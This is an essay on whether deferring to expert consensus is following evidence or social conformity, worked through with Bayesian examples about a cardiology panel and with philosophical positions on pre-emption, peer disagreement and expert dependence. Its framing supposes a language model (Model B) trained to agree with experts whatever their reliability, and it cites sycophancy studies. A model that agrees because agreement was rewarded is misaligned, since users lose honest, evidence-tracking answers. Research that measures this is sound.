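# Does deferring to expert consensus count as following the evidence or as social conformity?

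## The question and its terms

Deferring to expert consensus means believing something, or believing it more firmly, because nearly all the people competent on the question believe it. Much of what anyone knows about medicine, history or physics depends on this practice. Philosophers working in social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another, have long asked when it is reasonable. The same question now arises for large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large collections of human writing. A model may side with the experts because their agreement is a good sign of the truth, or because agreement was rewarded during training, in which case its answer looks more like social conformity.

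Suppose a user asks a language model whether a certain heart drug lowers mortality. Given that a panel of twelve cardiologists says it does, the model answers yes with 95% confidence. Two models could give this answer for different reasons. Model A gives it because such panels are usually right, so its confidence would drop if it were told that this panel had been right only half the time. Model B gives it because its training penalised disagreement with panels, so it would still answer yes with 95% confidence if it were told the same thing.

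The original answer does not show whether deferring to experts was following the evidence or social conformity. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the user's statement justifies), describes the same difficulty with users' opinions. A model's shift towards the user's view may be flattery or a rational response to what the user has just said.

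### Why deference looks like conformity

People often think that someone who follows the evidence examines it himself, for example by reading the trials, while someone who follows incentives says whatever is rewarded. On this view, a model that takes the panel's word can only be conforming, because it never weighed the trials. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* traces this view to the British Royal Society, which in 1660 adopted the motto *nullius in verba*, "take no one's word for it".

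There is also some evidence for the conformity answer, because people do go along with others for reasons that have little to do with truth. In *Believing to belong*, De Cruz (2020) argues that the need to belong is a separate reason for accepting what others say, and that it sometimes leads people to accept testimony from a source they think inaccurate. She is responding to the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues more charitably that people favour speakers from their own group because shared membership suggests that the speaker means them well, so even this preference is an indirect way of aiming at the truth. Their dispute concerns people who reject a consensus. In 2018, 89% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans in the United States believed that human activity causes global warming, while surveys put agreement among climate scientists at about 97%. But the same question applies to people who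 accept the consensus, some of whom may do so in order to belong.

But testimony (what someone says or writes, taken as a reason to believe it) can itself be evidence. David Hume thought so, and Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* explains his reasoning: we learn from experience that what people report tends to be true, just as we learn that smoke comes from fire. If cardiologists are more likely to endorse a drug that works than one that doesn't, their endorsement is evidence that the drug works. A model that had no access to the trials and ignored the panel would be discarding evidence. So the fact that a model defers doesn't show whether it resembles A or B.

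### Confidence and Bayes' rule

Confidence here means a probability, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement describes this as the usual practice, somewhat artificial but useful for precision. Someone who is 0.95 confident that the drug lowers mortality assigns a probability of 0.05 to the possibility that it does not.

Bayes' rule gives the change that a new piece of evidence should make to such a number. It is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 80% becomes 4 to 1:

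odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, it is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

Someone who has no idea whether the drug works starts at even odds. One cardiologist says it does. She is right 80% of the time, whether or not a drug works, so she says yes to 80% of the drugs that work and to 20% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, and confidence rises from 50% to 80%. A listener who began with a confidence of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would end at even odds after the same testimony. If the cardiologist were right only half the time, the ratio would be 1 and her answer should not change anyone's confidence.

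In the example, 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from even odds, one cardiologist this accurate raises them to 4 to 1, so the other eleven must raise them by a further factor of nearly 5. Whether they do so depends on their independence, that is, on whether one member's error makes another's more likely, given the true answer.

### First-order and higher-order evidence

First-order evidence, such as the trial data for the heart drug, bears directly on the question. Higher-order evidence concerns how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her data strongly support that conclusion. Then she notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning without their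 feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, yet it seems reckless for her to stay confident. Philosophers disagree about whether she must lower her confidence and, if so, why.

They also disagree about how to define the term. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, reject the simple definition of higher-order evidence as any evidence about what one's evidence supports. An ordinary opinion poll would then qualify, since a good poll for one party is also a sign that the evidence favours that party. They instead count evidence as higher-order with respect to a claim when it bears on belief in the claim *by way of* bearing on whether the evidence supports the claim, or on whether one's belief in it is rational.

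The panel's verdict can be first-order evidence, higher-order evidence, or both. If the cardiologists say that the drug lowers mortality, and the model had no prior view, Chen and Worsnip would call this ordinary testimony and therefore first-order evidence, because they hold that a reliable person's report is no different in kind from a reliable instrument's reading. (They note that some philosophers, including Richard Feldman, class testimony as higher-order because it shows that the speaker has evidence the hearer lacks.) But panels often say instead that the trials *support* the conclusion that the drug lowers mortality. That is a claim about the evidence, and it bears on the drug's effect only through that evidence. If the model had already reviewed the trials and concluded that the drug does nothing, the panel's disagreement would both count against that conclusion and suggest that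 the model had misread the trials.

### Deference, evidence-tracking and incentives

Deference means basing one's confidence in a claim wholly or partly on what someone else believes. Partial deference adds the experts' verdict to one's other evidence, as Bayes' rule does by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. Some philosophers hold that a real authority's opinion should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them, a view known as pre-emption.

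Identifying the kind of deference does not explain why someone defers. Two further terms help distinguish the reasons. Agreement is evidence-tracking when the confidence behind it would change if the evidence were different, including evidence about how reliable the people testifying are. Agreement is incentive-driven when it would change if its rewards or penalties were different while the evidence stayed the same. A language model in use typically receives no reward for the answer it is giving, so applying the second definition to a model means comparing it with a copy trained on the same texts under different penalties.

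A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* shows why a true answer from a good source is not enough for evidence-tracking. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin tells him truthfully, and with excellent grounds, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes him, but would have believed him just as firmly despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking, so several philosophers deny that Quinn knows it. Model B's relation to the panel is roughly the same as Quinn's to Kevin. Even if the panel is excellent and the answer is correct, Model B's confidence has no connection to the panel's quality.

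Deferring to expert consensus can be partly following the evidence and partly social conformity. For example, a model's confidence might fall if the expert panel's record worsened, and also if training stopped penalising dissent.

### What counts as a consensus

Expert consensus is agreement among nearly all the people competent on a question, whether or not they reached it independently. "Nearly all" is vague, and probably has to be. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, points out that a 51% to 49% split is only a majority, while requiring 100% would exclude cases that people readily call a consensus, such as the reported 97% agreement on human-caused global warming. He concludes that the share needed varies with the context, and reserves "unanimity" for agreement without exception. The Journalist's Resource also warns reporters that there is no set threshold.

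In *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press, 2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes that an international consensus above 95% marks an established fact if it results from scientific work in a large and diverse community. He says no scientific claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned. His threshold is for treating a matter as settled, which takes more than a consensus. The historical claim also depends heavily on the phrase "large and diverse", because a defender can often respond to an example of a collapsed consensus by saying that the community was too small or too uniform.

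Twelve cardiologists are too few to form a scientific consensus on any of these accounts. Dellsén notes that it sounds odd to say a few scientists have reached one. A panel's verdict is closer to a report of what cardiologists think, and the quality of that report depends on who chose the twelve and how.

Someone also has to decide who is competent. In June 2023, for *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. They received 6,807 responses. They looked for clear cases of scientists rather than defining the term, generally choosing people with a university affiliation and a doctorate or equivalent in a relevant field, and sorted them into five broad fields, including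 physics and the health sciences. Vickers and colleagues argue against asking only specialists, as critics might prefer, because small groups of specialists invite echo chambers and talk of "true experts" has been used to shut out important voices. But breadth has a drawback too. A poll of all physicians about the heart drug would produce a much bigger number than a poll of the cardiologists who know the trials, but many of the added physicians might know about the drug only from guidelines that those cardiologists wrote.

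Experts can agree on a claim by believing it, but Dellsén describes two other kinds of consensus. In a credence-consensus, most members' confidence falls within a small margin of the same number. Twelve cardiologists who all put the chance that a drug works between 55% and 65% have a credence-consensus, but if they publish a plain "yes", readers may think they are much more confident than that. In an acceptance-consensus, members treat the claim as true for some purpose, such as writing a guideline, whether or not they believe it. A group can even assert something that none of its members believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony discusses a United Nations population report that made a combined claim about three regions. Each commissioner had worked on a separate part, so none of them had believed the combined claim, or had grounds to believe it, before the report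 came out.

Public endorsement is therefore a weaker sign than belief. Dellsén adds that scientists have, in documented cases, reached a consensus for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so incentives can drive the experts' own agreement, and a model that tracked their reliability perfectly would have to allow for that. Anonymous surveys help somewhat because they make dissent less risky. Vickers and colleagues left out any field at an institution with fewer than ten scientists, to make it very unlikely that anyone could work out how a particular person had voted.

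### How human opinion reaches a language model

A language model cannot test the heart drug itself, so what it learns about the drug comes from people, by three routes. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing that includes trial reports, guidelines, newspaper summaries and patients' complaints. Opinions that appear often in this writing have more influence than opinions nobody wrote down. In preference training, people, or another model trained on people's judgements, then compare candidate answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters mark down answers that contradict cardiologists, the result may be something like model B, but it could also be a model that gives cardiologists weight because they tend to be right. The third route is the prompt. If a user pastes in the panel's verdict and the model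 revises its answer, that is in-context updating. Experimenters can study this route most directly because they can change the prompt and leave everything else alone. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) compares a model's response to a neutral question with its response to the same question accompanied by a false claim from an authority, and measures how its confidence shifts between the correct answer and the false one. The influences of training text and preference training are much harder to separate, because both shape the same parameters before anyone asks about the drug.

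## How one expert's opinion can be evidence

Suppose one cardiologist says that a heart drug lowers mortality. How much her statement should change a listener's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she is to say this if the drug lowers mortality than if it doesn't.

Take a sceptical listener. Martin, a layman, has read the trials and found them unconvincing, and he puts the chance that the drug works at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. The cardiologist is right 90% of the time, whether or not a drug works, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. By Bayes' rule, his new odds are

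3/7 × 9 = 27/7

Odds of 27 to 7 are a probability of 27/34, or about 79%. Martin should now think that the drug probably works, though he will be less sure than someone who started at even odds, who would reach 90% after the same testimony.

### What fixes the likelihood ratio

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, compares other people's opinions to litmus paper. A chemist treats red paper as evidence of acid because she thinks the colour reliably indicates acid. Kelly thinks a person's judgement becomes evidence in exactly the same way. The cardiologist's yes is not evidence that the drug works if she would have said yes even had it been useless, just as litmus paper that turned red in every liquid would not be evidence of acid.

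Competence usually raises the likelihood ratio, but an expert's overall accuracy doesn't determine it. A generous cardiologist might say yes to 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, while a cautious one says yes to 30% of the drugs that work and only 1% of those that don't. If half of all drugs work, each cardiologist is right about 65% of the time. But a yes from the generous one has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises Martin's confidence that the drug works from 30% to 39%, while a yes from the cautious one has a ratio of 30 and raises it to 93%.

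An expert's testimony can also be worthless as evidence even when her record is good. Kelly describes a forecaster whose predictions of rain come true 80% of the time. That would be impressive in a dry town, but in a town where it rains on 80% of days anyway, her predictions of rain would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener who knew the climate would learn nothing from them.

Sincerity matters because it affects how likely the expert is to say yes when the answer is no. Suppose Martin thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the cardiologist takes money from the manufacturer and would endorse the drug whatever she thought of it. The probability that she says yes is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 if the drug works, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3.3, down from 9, so Martin ends up 58% confident that the drug works instead of 79%. The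 arithmetic would be the same if the one-in-five chance were that she was going along with her department.

An expert can give good evidence for something she doesn't believe. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) mentions a creationist teacher whose faith prevents her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but who reliably teaches it to her students. Her students still have reason to listen, because she follows a syllabus that depends on the truth.

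### Complete deference

Martin has so far treated the cardiologist as an instrument and kept his own starting point. He could go further and simply adopt her confidence. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a formal principle for this kind of complete deference. In its simplest form, it is

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

Elga gives the example of his local weather forecaster. If he learns that her probability for rain is 60%, his is 60% too. He calls someone treated this way an "expert", which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning.

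If the cardiologist is 90% confident and Martin treats her as an expert in Elga's sense, he should be 90% confident too. Suppose she started at even odds and then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If Martin updated on the same evidence from his own, more sceptical starting point, he would reach only 79%. To reach 90%, he also has to give up his initial scepticism.

Elga points out that complete deference involves trusting the forecaster in two respects, her information and her judgement, and that either can fail. She may have plenty of data but be too drunk to interpret it. Or she may be sober and skilled but unaware that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. If her probability for rain is 5%, he would be wrong to copy it, since the seeding makes rain much more likely, and also wrong to ignore it. He should adopt the probability that she would have if she knew about the seeding.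 Elga calls an advisor whom one treats like this a guru:

P(H | the advisor has probability function P′) = P′(H | X)

Here P′ stands for the advisor's probabilities and X for whatever the listener knows that the advisor doesn't. If X is nothing, the guru formula gives the same answer as the expert formula.

Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to treat anyone as an expert or a guru. If his forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Bayes' rule explains why. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 barely raises a probability of one in a billion, and the report is itself a sign that the forecaster is less accurate than usual. Elga adds that even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people can be wrong about who the good advisors are.

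### More information or better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall similarly distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database expert deserves deference because she has more information, and an analyst expert because she is better at judging what a given body of information supports, even if she has no more of it than anyone else. Elga's guru is an analyst expert. Most cardiologists are both, and for a patient who knows nothing about the drug, it hardly matters which quality he is relying on.

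For someone who has read the trials, it matters whether an expert's advantage is that she has read more or that she has better judgement. Suppose Martin has now read everything the cardiologist has. If her only advantage was having read more, he learns nothing new from her opinion. If he has also found a trial that she missed, adopting her level of confidence would mean ignoring that trial. But if she has better judgement, he still has reason to consult her. He may know every figure in a trial report without knowing that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate a drug's benefit. In that case he should ask what she would conclude from all the trials he knows about, including any that she has not seen.

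A language model may be in much the same position. Its training text may include more trial reports than any cardiologist has read, so it has less reason to consult one just to learn what the trials found. But it may still weigh those reports less well than a cardiologist does.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Martin had his own reasons for doubting the drug. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends pre-emption in her book *Epistemic Authority*, so she would have the cardiologist's opinion replace those reasons. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also holds that Martin's reason to agree doesn't depend on what the cardiologist happens to believe, so if the cardiologist had believed the opposite, Martin would have had reason to believe the opposite too.

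Martin doesn't have to forget the trials. Zagzebski compares him to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but neither fact affects her decision.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from Joseph Raz, whose account of political authority Zagzebski adapts. Applied to Martin, it goes roughly like this:

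1. Martin wants to have true beliefs about which drugs work, and to avoid false ones.
2. He judges, after doing his honest best to get at the truth, that he is more likely to succeed by believing what the cardiologist believes than by working it out himself.
3. If he weighs her opinion against his own reasons, his own reasons will sometimes win.
4. When he ends up agreeing with her, he will be wrong as often as she is. When he overrules her, he will be wrong at his own, higher rate.
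5. So he does best by always believing what she believes, and he can do that only if her opinion replaces his reasons.

Suppose that Martin's own readings of trials are right 70% of the time and that his mistakes are independent of hers. This fits his initial 30% confidence, since someone who starts at even odds and then reads a trial as negative should end up 30% confident. Out of 100 drugs, both of them will be right about 63, she alone about 27, he alone about 7, and neither about 3. If Martin always follows her, he is right about 90 drugs. If he overrules her in a quarter of their 34 disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which, he is right about only 85.

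Zagzebski also appeals to experiments in which rats do better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always predict green, so they are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by predicting green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that the argument supports following the cardiologist but not pre-emption. Martin could keep all his own reasons and still follow her every time, because her opinion outweighs them. His reading has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 against the drug and hers has a ratio of 9 in its favour, so if he weighs them properly he will always side with her. The only difference is that when they disagree he will be 79% confident in her opinion, which is how often she is right in those cases (27 times out of 34), whereas pre-emption would make him 90% confident.

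Lackey also denies that always following the authority is the best policy. Martin would do better to follow the cardiologist except when he knew that she was wrong, or when what she said was highly doubtful. If he felt certain in four of their disagreements and was right in three, following his own view in those four would get him 92 drugs right instead of 90. But he could spot those cases only by using the reasons that pre-emption requires him to set aside. Lackey's policy does require Martin's certainty to be a better guide than his ordinary judgement, and a person who is bad at reading trials may also be bad at knowing when he has read one well.

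Her other objections concern what pre-emption would permit. Suppose a churchgoer regards his pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows about men and women, it is rational for him to believe the pastor. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that the speaker is no authority. A patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life would trust his own belief about pills more than he trusts the doctor. Lackey doesn't see how anyone could find such a claim outrageous without comparing it with his other evidence, and that comparison looks like ordinary weighing of evidence.

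Insular groups pose a related problem. Zagzebski also justifies deferring on the ground that the authority's beliefs are more likely to survive one's own conscientious reflection. Someone raised among white supremacists might honestly judge this true of her group's beliefs, since the group has shaped the way she reflects. Lackey also raises two practical worries. When two authorities contradict each other, a listener who is not allowed to weigh them has no obvious way to choose. And someone who later stops trusting his authority may have no evidence of his own to rely on.

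She would have Martin treat the cardiologist as an advisor, as jurors treat an expert witness. Jurors hear the witness, often along with one for the other side, and then weigh everything. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, adds a difficulty for pre-emption when the layperson and the expert agree. If Martin already believed that the drug worked, perhaps for the same reasons as the cardiologist, pre-emption would require him to discard those reasons on learning that the cardiologist shared them.

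### Authority as a defeater

Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority*, a paper that shares its main title with Zagzebski's book, defends a more limited kind of pre-emption. Their argument relies on undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that a piece of evidence doesn't support what it seems to support. In an example from Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, Fred sees widgets that look red, and then a trustworthy colleague tells him that they are under red light. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer use their appearance as evidence that they are.

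Constantin and Grundmann think that learning what an authority believes usually affects a layperson's evidence in a similar way. It gives Martin a reason to agree with the cardiologist and a reason to think that her belief comes from a better evaluation of the evidence he already has. If so, his own reading of the trials is like the colour of the widgets, and he should no longer rely on it directly.

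The figure of 79% assumed that Martin's mistakes were independent of the cardiologist's. Suppose instead that they use the same trials and his reading differs from hers only by random errors he adds. Once he knows her verdict, his own reading gives him no further information about the drug, and he should be 90% confident. If he sometimes notices things that she misses, he should be less confident than that. So the disagreement between weighing and pre-emption is partly an empirical one about the mistakes that laypeople and experts make.

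This may be the best case for pre-emption, but it covers only evidence the expert has already taken into account. If Martin has found a trial the cardiologist has never seen, her opinion can't be a better evaluation of it, so he may go on using the trial.

Grundmann also narrows the view to deal with outrageous claims. He agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's own answer fails, but he thinks an authority pre-empts only reasons that belong to her field. A patient needs no medical knowledge to reject advice to take 4,000 pills an hour, since that is more than one pill a second. He would have laypeople accept other absurd-sounding claims, because some of them are true. For example, if someone added 12 metres to a rope lying tightly around the equator, the rope could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess the gap would be close to zero. Grundmann's restriction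 creates a problem for the pastor's listener, because his reasons for rejecting the claim about women are moral, and morality is the field in which he defers to the pastor.

Philosophers still disagree about pre-emption. Hexsel defends Constantin and Grundmann's argument for it against some of Lackey's objections, while Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz argue in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption* that it is false on reasonable assumptions about reliability.

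### When the expert's grounds are already in hand

Suppose that the cardiologist gives Martin every trial and every argument behind her opinion. Her opinion should still count for him, because he can't be certain that he has understood what the trials support, and her reaction to them is evidence about that. A perfect reasoner who had the trials would learn nothing more about the drug from her opinion. Since it rests on the trials, adding it to them would count the same evidence twice.

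Kelly imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that the proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, taking care that they don't influence each other, and every one of them tells her it is unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain that the proof is sound. Her colleagues' verdicts are evidence against it, even though they are misleading.

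The case of Aisha, the pilot whose altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning), is similar. If she went by how often pilots at that altitude get fuel calculations right, she would be only about 50% confident that she has enough fuel. Kelly likewise says that someone who knows he is drunk should be less confident in his reasoning, even if it happens to be flawless.

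Like the altitude in Aisha's case, the cardiologist's disagreement is partly a sign that Martin may have misjudged his evidence. But the altitude gives Aisha no hint about which answer is correct, so it can only move her confidence towards 50%. The cardiologist says yes, which can raise Martin's confidence from 30% to well above 50%.

Kelly and philosophers with conciliatory views disagree about how far it should take him. Conciliatory philosophers, including Elga, think that disagreement calls for substantial compromise. Elga argues that a person should give the same weight to his own opinion and to that of an epistemic peer, someone he expects to be right just as often as he is when they disagree. Suppose that two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right each time they disagreed, he would eventually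 become extremely confident that he was the better judge merely by noticing that they disagreed, which Elga finds absurd.

He extends the view to people who are better or worse judges than oneself. Martin should set aside his own reasoning about this drug and ask how likely it is that the cardiologist would be right if the two of them disagreed. On the earlier numbers, that probability is 79%.

Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the evidence itself irrelevant. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, which supports a confidence of 20%. One reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, while the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supported. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers misread it as supporting 70% and 90%. They compromise on 80%, which is now reasonable on the equal weight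 view. If opinions are evidence in the same way as litmus paper, it is hard to see why they should be the only evidence that counts.

On Kelly's own total evidence view, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and what people have concluded from it. The peers at 20% and 80% should both end up somewhere between 20% and 50%. Sometimes one kind of evidence overwhelms the other. If friends are splitting a restaurant bill and one says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the others can dismiss his answer however good he usually is at arithmetic. Elga reaches the same verdict about a similar case for a different reason. Before doing the sum, one would expect to be right in any disagreement where the other person's answer looked insane.

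Kelly thinks Elga's argument about the horse races doesn't count against the total evidence view, because that view includes no general policy of favouring oneself. On this view, who should move further depends on who judged the evidence better. But the person who judged it worse may feel just as sure. Kelly accepts this, and denies that feeling equally sure makes the two equally reasonable. He may be right, but his view then gives Martin little help in working out whether he is the one who judged the evidence better.

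### What a well-informed deferrer should do

Martin has read the trials, doubts the drug, and has just heard the cardiologist say that it works. On Constantin and Grundmann's view, he should adopt her 90% confidence and stop relying on his own reading, provided she has evaluated the same trials and is better at it than he is. He still has to keep track of whether both conditions hold. On Elga's view, he should set his reading aside only while he estimates how often she would be right in a disagreement like this one, and he should end up about 79% confident that the drug works.

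On Kelly's view, it also matters whether Martin read the trials correctly. If they show no benefit, he should stay more sceptical than the cardiologist's record alone would justify. If he misread them, he should have been more confident of a benefit even before she spoke.

Lackey would have him question the cardiologist and weigh her explanation. She thinks experts should be able to answer such questions. In her example, an oncologist who hasn't seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, purely because a competent colleague said so. The oncologist may know the diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain it, and Lackey thinks this makes her flat assertion improper. A model that repeats a panel's verdict but can't provide any information about the trials would be in a similar position.

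All four positions make Martin's confidence depend on how reliable the cardiologist is. If he learned that her verdicts were no better than chance, even a defender of pre-emption would tell him to rely on his own reading of the trials. So a model that sides with her against trial data it has read isn't necessarily conforming, since it may have good reason to trust her judgement over its own.

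## When agreement among many experts adds evidence

Suppose each of the twelve cardiologists on the panel is right 80% of the time, and Martin now has no view about the drug. As before, one cardiologist's yes takes him from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second and a third also say yes, and reached their opinions independently, each multiplies the odds by 4 again, bringing them to 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. If all twelve independently said yes, the odds would be nearly 17 million to 1.

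Nobody should be that sure of a drug because twelve people endorse it. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the cardiologists are independent. If Martin hears from three cardiologists and two of them copied the other, he has heard only one independent opinion and should stay at 80%. The panel's verdict justifies the model's 95% confidence in the original example if the twelve together provide as much evidence as slightly more than two independent cardiologists, but not if eleven of them copied the twelfth.

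### Followers who add nothing

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, so anyone who gave weight to each reliable person would count the guru's opinion once for every follower.

Bayes' rule avoids this mistake. Write X for the fact that one expert believes the claim H, and Y for the fact that another expert believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both facts together is

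P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The left-hand bracket measures the evidence X provides alone, and the right-hand bracket measures what Y adds. A follower who always agrees with the guru will agree whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 1 and he adds no evidence.

A follower can agree much less reliably than this and still add no evidence. Suppose a junior doctor repeats a cardiologist's yes only 40% of the time, depending on whether he happened to attend her talk. If the rate is 40% whether or not the drug works, the bracket is 0.4 / 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add evidence, the junior doctor has to be more likely to agree with the cardiologist when she is right than when she is wrong.

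He could do this by running his own trial, or by listening to her reasons, looking for flaws she hadn't considered, and agreeing only after ruling them out. Suppose he accepts her yes whenever it is correct and catches half of her mistaken ones. The bracket is then 1 / 0.5 = 2, so Martin's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. A fully independent colleague as good as the cardiologist would have raised it to 94%.

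Martin will often not know how the experts influenced each other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may then treat their opinions as independent until he learns otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because two people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never met. I think this is true of cardiologists, most of whom learned from a small number of textbooks and read the same few journals.

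So when experts disagree, the larger side may have the weaker case. If ten cardiologists repeat their old teacher's yes and two others independently say no, the ratio is 4 in favour to 16 against, so Martin should be only 20% confident that the drug works. Similarly, Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

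Lahno (2014) argues in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* that a majority can mislead even when everyone judges independently and equally well. An expert's yes can be much stronger evidence than her no, though people who trust majorities tend to assume the two are equally strong. The cautious cardiologist from earlier, for example, says yes to 30% of the drugs that work and to 1% of those that don't. Her yes has a likelihood ratio of 30, but her no is weak evidence, with a ratio of about 0.7, because she also says no to most drugs that work. If three such cardiologists judge a drug independently and two say no, the combined ratio is 30 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15. Martin should then be 94% confident that the drug works, despite the two-to-one vote against it.

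### Choosing whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that followers add no evidence. He thinks Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and similar examples are unconvincing. People can show good judgement in choosing whom to follow, even if they show none afterwards.

Suppose two senior cardiologists disagree about the drug, and Martin can't tell which is better. Five junior doctors can't assess the trials either, but they have worked with both seniors and know something about how careful each one is. Each junior has a 60% chance of siding with the senior who is right, and then repeats whatever that senior says. If one junior sides with the senior who says yes, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and Martin's confidence goes from 50% to 60%. If all five choose separately and all side with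 that senior, the ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and his confidence should be 88%.

So devoted followers can add evidence. Goldman's formula gives the same result if Martin applies it before he knows whom the juniors will follow, because a junior is then more likely to agree with a senior who is right. The case counts against Goldman's informal version of his view, which treats a follower as merely a clone of the leader. But it gives little support for judging a view by how many experts hold it. If all five juniors picked the same senior because of a certain prize, they relied on one sign of quality, and Martin would learn hardly any more from five of them than from one.

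### Agreement that was predictable

In a 2013 paper, Lackey went further than Coady, doubting that anyone can define a kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out her argument and answers it. Its main example is a logic exam. A student who can't do a problem peeks at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written another, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth. Chad's answer seems to give the student no reason to prefer Beth's to Anna's.

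Lackey would ask how Chad copied. If Chad checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic before relying on her, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly and would have copied from anybody, he isn't reasoning well enough to count as Beth's peer, which already explains why his answer is worthless as evidence. Lackey concludes that among peers we never need to say that an opinion is worthless *because* it depends on another.

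Barnett replies that this works only if peers are people who reason equally well. If peers are people who are equally accurate, then Chad is Beth's peer, since he gives the same answers. Barnett also offers a case in which nobody reasons badly. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. One person, Dawn, uses head movements instead, and her method is also right 90% of the time. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should be 50% confident that it is male, because one of the two methods has failed and he can't tell which.

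In Barnett's view, the trouble with the millions' agreement is that anyone who knew about the method could have predicted it. This is a problem even if they never met and so couldn't have copied each other. On his account, one opinion is completely dependent on another when it would have been rational, in advance, to be certain of the first given the second, and a completely dependent opinion adds no further evidence.

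This gives sensible answers about Chad. If the student knew that Chad would copy Beth whatever she wrote, Chad's answer adds no evidence. If Chad would copy her only if he judged her reliable, and the student didn't know how he would judge her, his copying shows that he trusted her, which gives the student a reason to trust her too. If the student already knew that Chad had judged Beth reliable, that judgement is still evidence for her answer, but seeing him copy it isn't *further* evidence. The student would have had just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had missed the exam.

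But one expert's opinion can help predict another's even when the two are independent. Two independent cardiologists who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of drugs because both tend to be right. Barnett therefore defines complete independence by holding the truth fixed. Once we know whether the drug works, learning one cardiologist's opinion must not change the probability of the other's.

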